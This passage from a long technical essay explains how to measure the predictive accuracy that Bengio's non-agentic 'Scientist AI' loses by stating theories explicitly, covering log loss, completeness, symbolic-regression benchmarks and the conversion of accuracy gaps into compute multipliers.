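These three terms are the format loss, the search loss and the inference loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that U is 10, B is 11, F is 16 and R is 18. The gap is then 8, of which the format accounts for 1, poor search for 5 and poor calculation for 2. Better search and calculation could in principle recover 7 of the 8 points without changing the rule.

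To measure format loss in a simulated world, the tester can supply the true law, which is known, and check how well the closest permitted theory predicts. The comparator, U, should get the same hint, as it did in the Yuh experiment, because otherwise B benefits from knowledge that U had to extract from data. BoxingGym can't reveal a format loss of this kind, because each of its settings is a probabilistic program and the format can always express the true theory.

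The formula language that Yuh and colleagues used was narrower. On most tasks it allowed up to six coefficients and fifteen operations, and it couldn't express several true laws. One law of light needs sines and cosines, which were available only for the force experiments. The law for choices between money now and money later needs the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which the language lacked. But an inexact theory may still be good enough. The language included the tanh function, and a suitably scaled S-curve built from it stays within one percentage point of the cumulative curve everywhere.

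In real science, nobody can supply the true theory. The tester can instead use the best theory found by human experts or a very long search. If a better one exists, the estimate of B will be too high, and some of the apparent format loss will be search loss.

**Search loss.** The tester can check whether the system failed to find a good theory by adding one to its list of candidates and measuring how far the error falls. Murphy gives an example of this failure from simulated chemistry. The true law was a fairly short formula with temperature inside an exponential. After 15 experiments, a rival system called LLM-AutoSciLab returned a formula that raised temperature to the power 25.8 and multiplied the result by a constant of about 10^−69. Its error was 0.75, and a pass required an error below 0.05. Murphy's system found the true formula with three unnecessary factors attached, and its error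 was 0.033. On another reaction, LLM-AutoSciLab passed and Murphy's system failed.

A system can also propose the right theory and then fail to choose it. In the Yuh experiment, the true formula was always among the candidates, but on the BoxingGym tasks Claude picked it in only 5 of 27 runs. Software that compared the formulas by how well they explained the data picked it in 17. A developer who sees this pattern should improve how the system scores theories before generating more proposals.

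**Inference loss.** The leakage test of running the theories alone also helps detect inference loss. Answers that are less accurate than the theories' exact consequences point to bad calculation. For example, if a theory implies a 68% chance of rain in the garden and the inference machine gives 60%, the error is in the calculation. Exact calculation gets harder as causes are added, because each yes-or-no cause doubles the number of combinations to add up. Twenty causes give about a million combinations, which is still easy, but fifty give about 10^15.

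Murphy's tests on simulated nerve cells give an idea of how large this kind of loss can be. He kept the candidate equations and the recorded data the same and changed only the method of calculation. In one cell, the error was 0.38 when the method simulated the random behaviour of the ion channels and averaged over many possible constants, and 7.41 when it ignored the randomness and used the single best-fitting set of constants. Not all of that difference is inference loss in the strict sense, because the constants are part of the theory, and leaving out the randomness arguably changes the theory too.

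The three losses also interact. On the BoxingGym tasks, fitting the constants properly while keeping Claude's choice of formula, which was often wrong, raised the relative error from 0.87 to 1.39. When software also chose the formula, the error fell to 0.67. A developer who tested only the fitting step would have concluded that it was harmful, so the corrections are worth testing together as well as one at a time.

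### Keeping agency out of the comparison

A Scientist AI differs from a commercial agent in more than the format of its theories. In a 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio ruled out any two-way interaction between the system and the world during training, including reinforcement learning from its real-world prediction errors. He compared the system to a theoretical scientist who tries to explain data but doesn't plan experiments. A commercial agent may have been trained extensively through such interaction, and when it answers a question it may also search the web, run code and check its own work over dozens of steps.

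If such an agent beats a Scientist AI that writes its theories as programs, the format may explain little of the gap. Separating the effect of the format from the effect of giving up agency takes four systems, a predictor and an agent, each with and without the format rule. The difference between the two predictors is what a non-agentic system loses to the format. The difference between the two systems without the rule is the loss from giving up agency. Testing the agent with the rule shows whether the combined loss is the sum of these two. It may not be, because an agent that can run its own experiments might find good theories more easily and so lose less from having to write them down.

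Existing experiments don't fill in this table. The systems that Murphy and Yuh and colleagues built choose their own experiments and use ordinary commercial language models, so their results can't show how much non-agentic training reduces performance. The test with 20 random observations at least removes the choice of experiments.

The comparison should also match the surrounding software. In the 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues put any agency the system needs into separate, auditable code that calls the Predictor and may use other tools. A comparison with a commercial agent should therefore give the Predictor such code, with the same tools and number of steps as the agent. The design also lets a guardrail withhold an answer when releasing it seems too dangerous. Withheld answers may make the system less useful to users, but a tester who scores them as wrong will attribute the guardrail's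 effect to the format.

### LawZero's planned comparison

According to a May 2026 summary by 80,000 Hours, LawZero plans to train small models from scratch with the Scientist AI objective and compare them with normal models of the same size and training data. It also plans to fine-tune existing open-weight models to behave more like a Scientist AI. Fine-tuning gives up the mathematical guarantees but could quickly show whether honesty improves without a collapse in ability. LawZero had raised about $35 million by then, while a full-scale model would cost billions, so small models are the realistic place to start.

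The paper that followed in July 2026 makes a formal argument and doesn't report results from such a test. Bengio and colleagues say there that their safety argument doesn't establish competitive accuracy, which rests on separate assumptions. They also don't give a finished algorithm for preparing the data, which means converting ordinary text into statements marked either as facts or as things somebody claimed. The head-to-head test will need a working version of that algorithm.

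Even if the two models had the same size and training data, they would still use different amounts of computing. Adding a source and date to a sentence makes it longer, so the same text may take more computing to process. The Explainer also needs training, and averaging over its proposals adds to the computing needed for each answer. LawZero could report the total computing for both models, or train the normal model for longer to make up the difference.

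LawZero's design is looser than the explicit-theory format, so measuring the performance lost to the format would take a third small model, trained on the same data with the same objective, that has to write every theory as a program or a causal graph. The gap between that model and LawZero's would be the performance lost to the format, and the gap between LawZero's model and the normal one would be the performance lost to the rest of the design.

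## Measuring the gap in predictive accuracy

Once the two systems match, the tester must score their answers. A Scientist AI answers in probabilities, and counting right and wrong answers ignores most of the information in those probabilities.

### Log loss

In the garden program, the chance of rain when the grass is wet is 68%. If one system gives a 68% chance of rain every morning when the grass is wet and another gives 99%, both are predicting rain, so both are right on 68% of those mornings. But anyone who trusts the 99% figure will expect to be wrong on 1% of those mornings and will be wrong on 32%.

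Log loss tells the two systems apart. For each question, the tester takes the probability that the system gave to whatever actually happened, takes the natural logarithm and changes the sign. The log loss is the average over all n questions:

log loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

The unit of loss is the nat. A system that gave the actual outcome a probability of 100% has a loss of zero on that question. At 50% the loss is 0.69 nats, and at 1% it is 4.6. Over many wet mornings, the system that answers 68% averages 0.63 nats and the one that answers 99% averages about 1.5. The second system is so overconfident that it does worse than someone who knows nothing and always answers 50%, which would average 0.69.

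If the true chance of an event is 68%, a system minimizes its expected log loss by answering 68%, so it can't gain by exaggerating or hedging. Squared error on probabilities has the same property, but it penalizes confident mistakes much less. If an event happens after a system gave it a chance of one in a thousand, the squared error is 0.998 and the log loss is 6.9 nats. If the system gave it one in a million, the squared error rises only to 0.999998, while the log loss doubles to 13.8 nats. Log loss is therefore the better choice for a guardrail that has to estimate small chances of serious harm.

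Log loss also fits how a Scientist AI weighs its theories. The negative of the total log loss of a theory's predictions is the logarithm of P(D | T), the term that gives more weight to theories that fit the data better.

If a system gives zero probability to an outcome that then occurs, its log loss is infinite, so the tester should fix a minimum probability for both systems before the test. For measured quantities such as lengths, the score uses a probability density, so it depends on the units. Switching from metres to centimetres adds ln 100, or 4.6 nats, to both systems' scores but leaves the gap unchanged.

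Calibration is a narrower test, which a system passes if the events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. In the garden, it rains on 30% of mornings, so someone who says "30% chance of rain" every morning is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.61 nats. Someone who checks the grass and says 68% when it is wet and 5% when it is dry is also calibrated but scores a better 0.37. Calibration alone therefore can't measure the gap, but it can help explain one. If the restricted system's only problem is overconfidence, a small correction fitted on separate data will fix it. The tester should apply the same kind of correction to the comparator and report the gap before and after.

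### The noise ceiling and completeness

No system given only the wet grass can average an error below 0.63 nats on those mornings, because the rest depends on chance. This limit is the noise ceiling, the best performance possible with the information available. On a scale of errors, it is the lowest possible value. The ceiling depends on the predictor's information as well as on what it predicts, so adding a barometer in the garden would move it.

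Without a ceiling, an error figure is hard to interpret. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out that 55% accuracy would be a striking success at predicting whether a stock will rise and a terrible result for the movement of the Earth. They propose measuring how much of the achievable improvement a theory delivers:

completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − best achievable error)

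The naive error is the prediction error of a simple rule, such as guessing at random. A theory that does no better than this rule has a completeness of 0%, and one that reaches the noise ceiling has a completeness of 100%.

In an invented example that later sections will reuse, a developer asks both systems to forecast which of three results each experiment in a large set will give. The naive rule, which always gives the overall frequency of each result, has a log loss of 1.00 nats, and the noise ceiling is 0.60 nats.

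| Invented example | Log loss (nats) | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Naive rule | 1.00 | 0% |
| Restricted system | 0.68 | 80% |
| Unrestricted comparator | 0.64 | 90% |
| Noise ceiling | 0.60 | 100% |

The accuracy gap is 0.04 nats, which means that the comparator assigns the actual result about 4% more probability than the restricted system does, on a geometric average. Over 1,000 independent experiments, this compounds to a factor of about 2 × 10^17 in favour of the comparator.

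People with different interests could describe this invented result very differently and all be correct. The restricted system's error is 6% higher, its completeness is 10 points lower, and its avoidable error, meaning the distance from the ceiling, is twice as large. A developer should publish the four log losses so that readers can calculate whichever figure they need.

The test also has to be large enough to detect a gap of 0.04. Both systems answer the same questions, so the tester can average the differences between them on each question. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats (also invented), 100 questions give a standard error of 0.05, which is larger than the gap itself. With 2,500 questions the standard error is 0.01. The questions have to be reasonably independent, which 2,500 questions about the same ten experiments would not be.

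### How complete existing theories are

Fudenberg and colleagues estimated the best achievable error with a lookup table. For each question, the table predicts the average or most common answer that people gave in the training data. With enough answers per question, no other rule that uses the same inputs can do noticeably better.

They tried this on three kinds of human behaviour. In the first dataset, 179 students said how much money they would accept in place of each of 50 gambles. The theory was cumulative prospect theory, which has four fitted constants and in which people can treat gains and losses differently and misjudge probabilities. In the second, people chose moves in simple games, and the theory was that players reason only a few steps ahead about each other. In the third, online workers typed made-up sequences of coin tosses, and the task was to predict the eighth toss from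 the first seven, using the theory that people expect streaks to reverse.

| Task | Naive error | Theory's error | Lookup table's error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values of gambles | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| Games with no dominated move | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Games with one move that is clearly best against random play | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
| Imitation coin tosses | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

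The games figures are the share of wrong predictions, and the others are squared errors. Almost none of the 67.38 error is avoidable, so its size doesn't show that the theory is poor. The coin-toss theory reduces the error from guessing by only 0.0008, which is a third of one percent of the reduction needed for perfect prediction but 14% of the reduction that is achievable. The same theory of games is 68% or 97% complete depending on which games the researchers include, so anyone reporting a completeness figure needs to describe the test questions too.

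A high score can also mean that a theory is flexible enough to fit almost anything. Fudenberg and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether this explains the 95% for prospect theory. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore reports completeness together with restrictiveness, a measure of how many conceivable patterns of behaviour the theory rules out. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) scores a theory over a distribution of possible constants instead of only the best-fitting ones, so a theory scores lower if many of the constants it permits fit badly. This score seems better suited to a Scientist AI, because the system averages over many theories.

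### Predicting human choices

Human choice is a good place to look for the gap, because researchers have tried hand-written theories, neural networks and machine-written programs on it.

The largest older comparison is *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021). The researchers collected people's choices between two gambles in 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. They trained a series of models, from strict to unconstrained, and tested each on about 1,000 problems held out of its training. The table gives the share of problems on which each model correctly predicted which gamble most people chose.

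| Model | What it assumes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | People weigh the subjective value of each payoff by its probability | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | People also distort the probabilities | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | People switch between two ways of valuing payoffs and two ways of distorting probabilities | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | Nothing | 84.81% |

On this measure, expected utility was 3.4 percentage points worse than the unconstrained network, and the mixture was only 0.7 points worse. By squared error, which Peterson and colleagues used as their main score, the mixture was slightly better than the network. A gap this small can change sign with the choice of score, so a developer should specify the score before running the test.

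These theories differ in how explicit they are. The expected utility model uses a neural network to learn how people value money, but this network turns one number into another, so anyone can plot it as a curve. A developer could replace it with a table of 20 points at 16 bits each, and the 320 bits would fit under most reasonable caps. The mixture is harder to read because two further networks take both gambles as input and set the weight of each valuation and each distortion. Under the format rule it is an open program, so its small loss is weak evidence about closed theories. The theories that people had written down in full did worse. Peterson and colleagues tested 21 other well-known theories, and none beat prospect theory.

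They also found that the ranking depends on the amount of data. Theories written by researchers tended to predict better than the machine-learning models with as few problems as earlier experiments had used, but they did worse with the full dataset. The straight line and the ninth-degree polynomial show the same effect. A single measurement of the gap therefore applies only to one size of dataset, so a developer could train both systems on, say, a tenth, a third and all of the data and report the gap at each size.

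Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) went much further towards an unrestricted predictor in *Centaur*. They fine-tuned a large language model on written records of 160 psychology experiments, covering more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the behaviour of people outside its training data better than existing cognitive models did. This is evidence that neural networks predict better than hand-written theories over a much wider range of tasks than choices between gambles.

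An unrestricted comparator doesn't need to contain a theory, so the critics' objection that prediction isn't explanation matters much less here. The objection is serious for anybody who wants to use Centaur to understand the mind. One published critique is titled *Centaur: A model without a theory*, and *Not Even Wrong* (2025), which cites it, is subtitled *On the Limits of Prediction as Explanation in Cognitive Science*.

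A bigger problem is that Centaur and the older theories receive different inputs. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) points out that classic models of risky choice take payoffs and probabilities as numbers, whereas models like Centaur take a description of the task in ordinary language. The wording of a task may affect what people choose, and a theory can't account for that effect if the wording isn't among its inputs. Some of Centaur's advantage may therefore come from a higher noise ceiling and not from the absence of a format rule. A fair test would give the explicit theory the same text, or at least variables that a language model has extracted from it.

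The hand-written theories also don't show the best the format can do, since people wrote them one at a time. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) instead generated theories with an adapted version of FunSearch, a tool in which a language model repeatedly rewrites short programs. The software scores each program by how probable it makes the observed choices, which amounts to log loss, then keeps the good ones and prompts the model for new variations. The data came from three species, including humans and rats, that were learning which options bring rewards. For each species, they found programs that predicted the choices better than the best existing cognitive models.

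Both sides of that comparison are explicit theories, so the improvement measures search loss. The gap between a neural network and the best hand-written model therefore overstates the accuracy lost to the format itself. To find how much of the gap remains, the tester would have to compare the programs' accuracy with that of a strong neural network trained on the same choices.

More accurate programs also tended to be harder to read. Castro described this trade-off in an online thread, *Can LLMs be used to discover interpretable models of human and animal behavior?* (2025), and said the team picked its final programs mostly for accuracy. If the format rule requires short programs, the relevant score is that of a shorter program, which is probably less accurate than the best one found.

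Later work continues in the same direction. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* presents DataDIVER, another system that derives models of learning from data. Its starting point is that hand-made models miss much of the behaviour even in their narrow domains. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) adds checks that human cognitive scientists usually make, because fit to the data alone doesn't guarantee a sensible model. Such checks are part of the reason for having explicit theories, but they may reduce accuracy somewhat. A developer who intends to apply them in use should also apply them when measuring the gap in accuracy.

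### Small tables of data

The gap may be slight when the data are a small table of numbers. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits such a table, and its standard benchmark is SRBench. Part of SRBench uses "black-box" problems, which are datasets whose true formula is unknown. The models that compete on these problems can be perfectly readable.

*Where are we now?* (Orzechowski, La Cava and Moore, 2018) compared four formula-search methods with nine standard machine-learning methods on nearly 100 problems. The formulas did well even against gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees and is usually very strong on tables, but finding them was slow. Formulas also did well in the 2021 edition of SRBench, a benchmark by some of the same researchers. According to *SRBench++*, a follow-up benchmark, recent methods that evolve a population of formulas tended to perform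 best on real-world tables.

It would be premature to conclude that formulas lose no accuracy on small tables. Imai Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) report in *Call for Action* that half of the black-box problems in the original benchmark were variations on one family of datasets, which biased the results. Their own edition, which Cava Lab's *SRBench* page lists as the current one, limits that family to a quarter of the problems. It tests 25 methods on 12 black-box datasets with between 47 and about 31,000 rows, and no method does best on all of them. But all 25 methods produce formulas, so the new edition can't show how far formulas lag behind other kinds of model. The main chart also uses each method's best test result out of 30 runs, which the researchers call optimistic. A user who runs a method 30 times won't know which run will do best on new data.

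The models that formulas are compared against have also improved. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on many tables, so it needs no tuning for a new one. *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) compared nine models on 54 datasets, and TabPFN came first on 42. Its lead was narrowest on behavioural and social data. A formula that matched the best alternatives of 2021 might therefore lose to TabPFN, but rankings don't show by how much, because they count narrow and wide wins the same.

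Formula search has improved too. Ortega, Muñoz Contreras and Trujillo (2026), in *Random Symbolic Boosting*, report first place on SRBench's real-world datasets and results competitive with leading black-box models on 200 classification problems. Their method generates a batch of random formulas, fits a weight to each so that the sum reduces the remaining error, then repeats with a new batch. The resulting formula is explicit but may be long. In an invented example, 20 rounds of 50 formulas produce 1,000 weights. At 16 bits each, the weights take 16,000 bits, which exceeds a 10,000-bit cap unless the fitting step sets many of them to zero. A table of symbolic regression results should therefore give the number of fitted constants next to each score.

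Very small tables make the noise ceiling hard to estimate. SRBench includes a 32-row table of Edwin Hubble's 1929 measurements of the distances and speeds of galaxies. The formula closest to Hubble's law explains 86% of the variation, and Imai Aldeia and colleagues attribute the shortfall to noise in the data. They warn that a more complicated formula with a higher score has often just fitted the noise. The table of planets that Johannes Kepler used has only six rows. The formula closest to his law had a near-perfect score but used a tanh function, which levels off as distance grows, while the time a planet takes to orbit the sun keeps increasing. With a quarter of the rows held out for testing, the score depends on one or two planets.

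### Errors that distort the gap

**Test data in the training set.** A large network can memorise test answers that appear in its training data, but a theory with a few dozen constants has no room for them. The overlap therefore helps the comparator more than the restricted system, and the gap looks too large. If the comparator in the invented example has memorised 5% of the test answers and gives each a probability of nearly 100%, its log loss falls from 0.64 to about 0.61, and the gap grows from 0.04 to 0.07 nats. If it has memorised 10%, its log loss is below 0.58, which is better than the noise ceiling of 0.60 and puts its completeness above 100%, a clear sign that something is wrong.

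The restricted system can also benefit if the training data of the language model that proposes its theories included the relevant law. Similarly, the training data of the language model underlying Centaur may have included descriptions of some of the experiments. The safest test questions are about results that nobody had obtained when training ended. Peterson and colleagues took a step in this direction by collecting choices on 1,000 more problems from new participants, and their main findings held up.

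A random split of one dataset is a limited test of a theory, because the same conditions can appear in both the training and test data. Fudenberg and colleagues split individual answers at random, so the same 50 gambles appear in both. They intended this, because a lookup table needs training data on each gamble, but the results don't show how well a theory predicts choices between new gambles. Comparing the two systems under unfamiliar conditions requires a separate test.

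When a lookup table isn't feasible, using the best neural network as the ceiling can overstate completeness. In the invented example, this changes the ceiling from 0.60 to 0.64. The network's completeness becomes 100% by definition, and the restricted system's rises from 80% to 89% although its answers are the same.

The games data show how much this can matter. Fudenberg and colleagues also trained an ensemble of decision trees, which had an error rate of 45% on games with no dominated move, against 41% for the lookup table. If they had used the trees as the ceiling, the theory's completeness would have been about 81% instead of 68%. Peterson and colleagues do use their unconstrained network to estimate the best possible performance, but they call the result a bound because a better model might exist.

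A lookup table can fail in the same direction if it has too few answers per question. The coin-toss data contain about 170 strings for each of the 128 possible openings. When Fudenberg and colleagues used only a tenth of the data, the table's error rose to 0.2592, worse than the 0.25 from always guessing 50%, so it was useless as a ceiling. In laboratory science, the best remedy is to repeat some experiments under identical conditions and see how much the results vary. Where that isn't possible, the developer should present completeness as an upper limit and rely on the gap in nats, which doesn't depend on the ceiling. The developer also needs the gap to convert lost accuracy into extra computing.

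**Averages can hide large failures.** In the invented example, an average gap of 0.04 nats could mean that the restricted system is slightly worse on every question, or that the two systems are equally good on 99% of questions and the restricted system is worse by 4 nats on the remaining 1%. On those questions, the restricted system gives the true outcome about one fifty-fifth of the probability that the comparator gives it. This matters little if the questions are about ordinary variation in crop yields, but if they are about which drug combinations are lethal, the average is close to irrelevant.

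Failures of this kind often have a pattern. When Peterson and colleagues looked for the problems on which the classic theories fell furthest behind the network, they found two types. In the first, every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other. The second set a likely loss against high uncertainty. So they gave their mixture model a separate rule for the first type, and the model did about as well as the network overall. The average gap alone would have shown that the theory was incomplete, but not where to fix it.

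SRBench's 2025 edition replaces single averages with a curve that shows how often a method reaches each possible score. A similar curve of the differences between the restricted system and the comparator would reveal a small group of very bad answers. Before the test, the tester should also choose some groups of questions, especially those where mistakes are dangerous, and then report the gap for each group and the average over the worst 1% of answers.

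## Converting the gap into a compute multiplier

A gap of 0.04 nats is hard for a developer to judge when deciding whether to accept the explicit-theory format. Developers improve predictions largely by using more compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into a system, so the compute multiplier expresses the loss in terms of compute.

### Compute-equivalent gain

The method was built to measure improvements. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted to compare things that developers do to a language model after its main training, such as letting it use a calculator or browse the web. Different improvements raise scores on different tests, and five points on one test may be harder to gain than five on another. So they converted every improvement into training compute:

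1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute that also has the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to perform that well.
4. Divide C′ by C. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

For example, Toolformer, a small language model that can call a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. Training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute, so the compute multiplier was more than 20.

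The same steps can measure a loss if we treat the format rule as the "improvement". If a restricted system trained with compute C only matches an unrestricted one trained with C/32, the restricted system's compute-equivalent gain is 1/32. The compute multiplier is the inverse, 32.

The multiplier depends heavily on the test. Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT's training was equivalent to multiplying compute by more than 3,900 for following instructions and by more than 130 on some other language tests, but they found no gain on many others. The format's multiplier will probably vary between kinds of scientific question too, so a single figure for "science" would be hard to interpret.

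### Deriving the multiplier

The part of a system's error above the noise ceiling is its reducible error, and in language models it tends to fall as a power of compute:

E(C) = k × C^(−a)

Here k is a constant, and the exponent a sets how quickly the error falls. Halving the error takes 4 times the compute if a is 0.5 and 1,024 times if a is 0.1.

Suppose both systems have used compute C, and their reducible errors are E_R for the restricted system and E_U for the unrestricted one. We want the smaller compute C′ at which the unrestricted system would have done only as well as the restricted one:

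E_U = k × C^(−a)

E_R = k × C′^(−a)

Dividing the second line by the first gives E_R / E_U = (C / C′)^a, so

compute multiplier = C / C′ = (E_R / E_U)^(1/a)

In the invented example from the section on accuracy, the reducible errors are 0.08 and 0.04 nats, a ratio of 2.

| Exponent a | Compute multiplier (invented example) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 1,024 |

The gap is the same in every row. When a is small, the comparator needs a lot of compute for each small improvement, so the accuracy the restricted system gives up is equivalent to a lot of compute. The formula uses only the comparator's exponent because the comparator is the system whose compute we imagine reducing.

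The formula also magnifies measurement error. With 2,500 test questions, the standard error of the gap in the invented example was 0.01 nats. At a = 0.2, a gap two standard errors smaller would give a multiplier of about 8, and one two standard errors larger about 98. With 40,000 questions, the range narrows to between 23 and 43. A test large enough to detect a gap may therefore be much too small to estimate the multiplier precisely.

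### Reading the multiplier off real training runs

A tester with enough resources for several training runs can train both systems at four or five compute budgets, score them on the same questions, and plot error against compute, which avoids having to assume an exponent. The multiplier at a given budget is that budget divided by the compute the comparator needs to match the restricted system's error at that budget.

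Each point should show the best result a system can get with its budget. Davidson and colleagues require this of the model being improved, and it is harder to achieve for the restricted system, which has to divide its compute between training networks and searching for theories. If the tester makes the networks a hundred times larger but still tries only a hundred candidate programs, the restricted system's error may stop falling because it has tried too few programs, rather than because of the format. The tester should therefore try several ways of dividing the compute at each budget.

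The tester also needs a rule for how much data the systems get. Language-model researchers usually give larger models more text, but a field with 3,000 careful measurements can't produce 300,000 just because the compute budget grows. The tester can increase the data with compute or hold it fixed, as long as both systems get the same data at each budget.

Training runs are expensive, so the points on the curve will usually be far apart, and the result depends on how the tester interpolates between them. Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *LeRoPE* when they measured a small improvement to the way language models keep track of word order. They trained models at five sizes, with at least a tenfold difference in compute between neighbouring sizes. Error falls steeply at first and then more slowly, so the true curve lies below a straight line drawn between two points.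 The line therefore overstates the compute the baseline needs to reach a given error, which made their improvement look more valuable than it was.

The same bias makes the loss from the format rule look smaller, because the comparator's compute is in the denominator. In the invented example with a = 0.2, suppose the tester has trained one comparator with a hundredth of the full compute and another with all of it. Their log losses are about 0.70 and 0.64, and the restricted system's is 0.68.

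| How the tester connects the two points | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Straight line on ordinary axes | 2.9 |
| Straight line with compute on a logarithmic scale | 21 |
| Straight line with compute and reducible error both on logarithmic scales | 32 |

Karypis and colleagues put compute on a logarithmic scale. Putting reducible error on a logarithmic scale too gives the exact answer here, but only because the invented curve is a perfect power law and we know the noise ceiling. With real data the ceiling is uncertain. They found that any assumed ceiling between 0.3 and 1.0 nats fitted their five points fairly well. At the largest size, the resulting multipliers ranged from 0.98 to 1.12. A multiplier below 1 was impossible because the improved model had lower error at every size. Their preferred estimate, which doesn't assume a ceiling, was 1.034.

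An error in the ceiling changes the multiplier most when the tester borrows the exponent from another study. With a = 0.2, the formula gives a multiplier of 13 if the tester puts the ceiling in the invented example at 0.58 instead of 0.60, and 243 if the tester puts it at 0.62. If the tester refits the exponent to the two comparator runs for each ceiling, the multipliers are much closer together, at about 30 and 38, because the restricted system's score lies between two measured scores. It is therefore worth training at least one comparator that does worse than the restricted system.

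A developer who can't do even that may still be able to state a bound, as Davidson and colleagues often did. If an existing unrestricted model with a tenth of the compute beats the restricted system on the same test, the multiplier is more than 10.

### Why one scale is not enough

The multiplier may change as both systems grow. The best evidence for this comes from a comparison that doesn't involve explicit theories. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on web text using either the LSTM, an older network that reads text one piece at a time, or the Transformer, the design behind current language models. The reducible error fell with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer.

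As a result, the LSTM fell further behind as the models improved. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to bring its reducible error down to 3.4 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats. With these exponents, every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute roughly doubles the multiplier. Someone who had measured the multiplier only at 3.4 nats would have badly underestimated how much extra compute the LSTM needs at lower error.

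Other changes barely affect the exponent. When Gundlach and colleagues also undid four later refinements to the Transformer, it went only from 0.093 to 0.089. Nobody knows which of these cases the explicit-theory format resembles.

Three versions of the invented example show how much this matters. Let c be compute relative to today, and let the unrestricted system's reducible error be 0.04 × c^(−0.2) in all three. The restricted system's error is 0.08 today in each version, but it falls in a different way:

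- **Parallel:** 0.08 × c^(−0.2). The restricted system improves at the same rate as the comparator.
- **Floor:** 0.02 + 0.06 × c^(−0.2). The format can't express part of the truth, so 0.02 nats of the error never goes away.
- **Steeper:** 0.08 × c^(−0.25). The restricted system makes better use of extra compute.

| Compute relative to today | Parallel | Floor | Steeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 32 | 14 | 101 |
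| 1/10 | 32 | 20 | 57 |
| 1 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 32 | 63 | 18 |
| 100 | 32 | 159 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 518 | 5.7 |

A developer who measured only today's systems would get a multiplier of 32 in every case. With a floor, however, a restricted system that has used 1,000 times today's compute predicts only as well as an unrestricted one that has used 1.9 times today's. A test at a hundredth of today's scale would also rank the formats wrongly, because the format that needs little extra compute at large scale would appear to need seven times as much compute as the one that becomes prohibitive. Gundlach and colleagues raise the same concern about research in general, warning that people who can run only small experiments will pass over methods that may do worse at small scale but better at large scale.

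The developer may also want to know how much compute the restricted system needs to match today's comparator. It needs 32 times today's compute if the curves are parallel, 16 times if the restricted curve is steeper and 243 times if the restricted curve has a floor. Once the comparator has used more than 32 times today's compute, its reducible error is below 0.02 nats, so a restricted system with that floor can't match it with any amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues describe the measure as undefined in such cases.

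Measuring at several scales is better than measuring at one, but extrapolating beyond them is still risky. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that language-model training had become 3,360 times more efficient by 2023, relative to LSTMs, by extending their curves to compute budgets far larger than those they tested. When they changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction and held the curve fixed at a point they had measured, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also note that researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers well but have published little on scaling LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. Systems that search for scientific theories are much less mature than LSTMs were, which is a reason to expect early multipliers to be too high.

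If a developer measures separate multipliers for the format and for giving up agency, then multiplies them, the total could easily be wrong. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from individual changes between their LSTM and their modern Transformer, they got 21.7, but the measured gain from all the changes together was only 7.9.

### The bitter lesson and program search

*The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, makes a well-known argument that the multiplier should grow. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that make use of more computation eventually outperform, by a large margin, methods that build in human ideas about a problem. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, building in researchers' own understanding helped at first and then held progress back.

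People like to state theories as programs and causal graphs, and these formats may help when data and compute are scarce. On this view, as compute grows, the unrestricted system should find patterns that no readable theory contains, and the restricted system's error curve should flatten toward a floor.

The usual reply is that program search benefits from compute too. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation. The format also restricts only how the system may state its findings, not what those findings can be about the world, so it builds in much less human knowledge than a chess program full of grandmasters' rules.

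The strength of this reply depends on the kind of search. A blind search that tries every program in order of length gains little from more compute, since each extra bit of length doubles the number of candidates. With 1,000 times the compute, it could cover programs about 10 bits longer, which isn't enough for one more 16-bit constant. Useful program search therefore relies on a language model to suggest promising candidates, and language models improve with scale. The BoxingGym results fit this, since explicit formulas began to do well there after researchers moved to a stronger language model and a larger search.

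Search can also take much less compute if the system can find the theory's parts separately. Suppose a theory consists of 100 parts of 20 bits each. A blind search for the whole theory would cover 2^2000 candidates, but separate searches for the parts would cover only about a million each, or roughly 100 million in total. The large networks of small mechanisms that Bengio and colleagues want would benefit from this. But the system has to be able to test each part by itself, which is difficult when the parts interact strongly.

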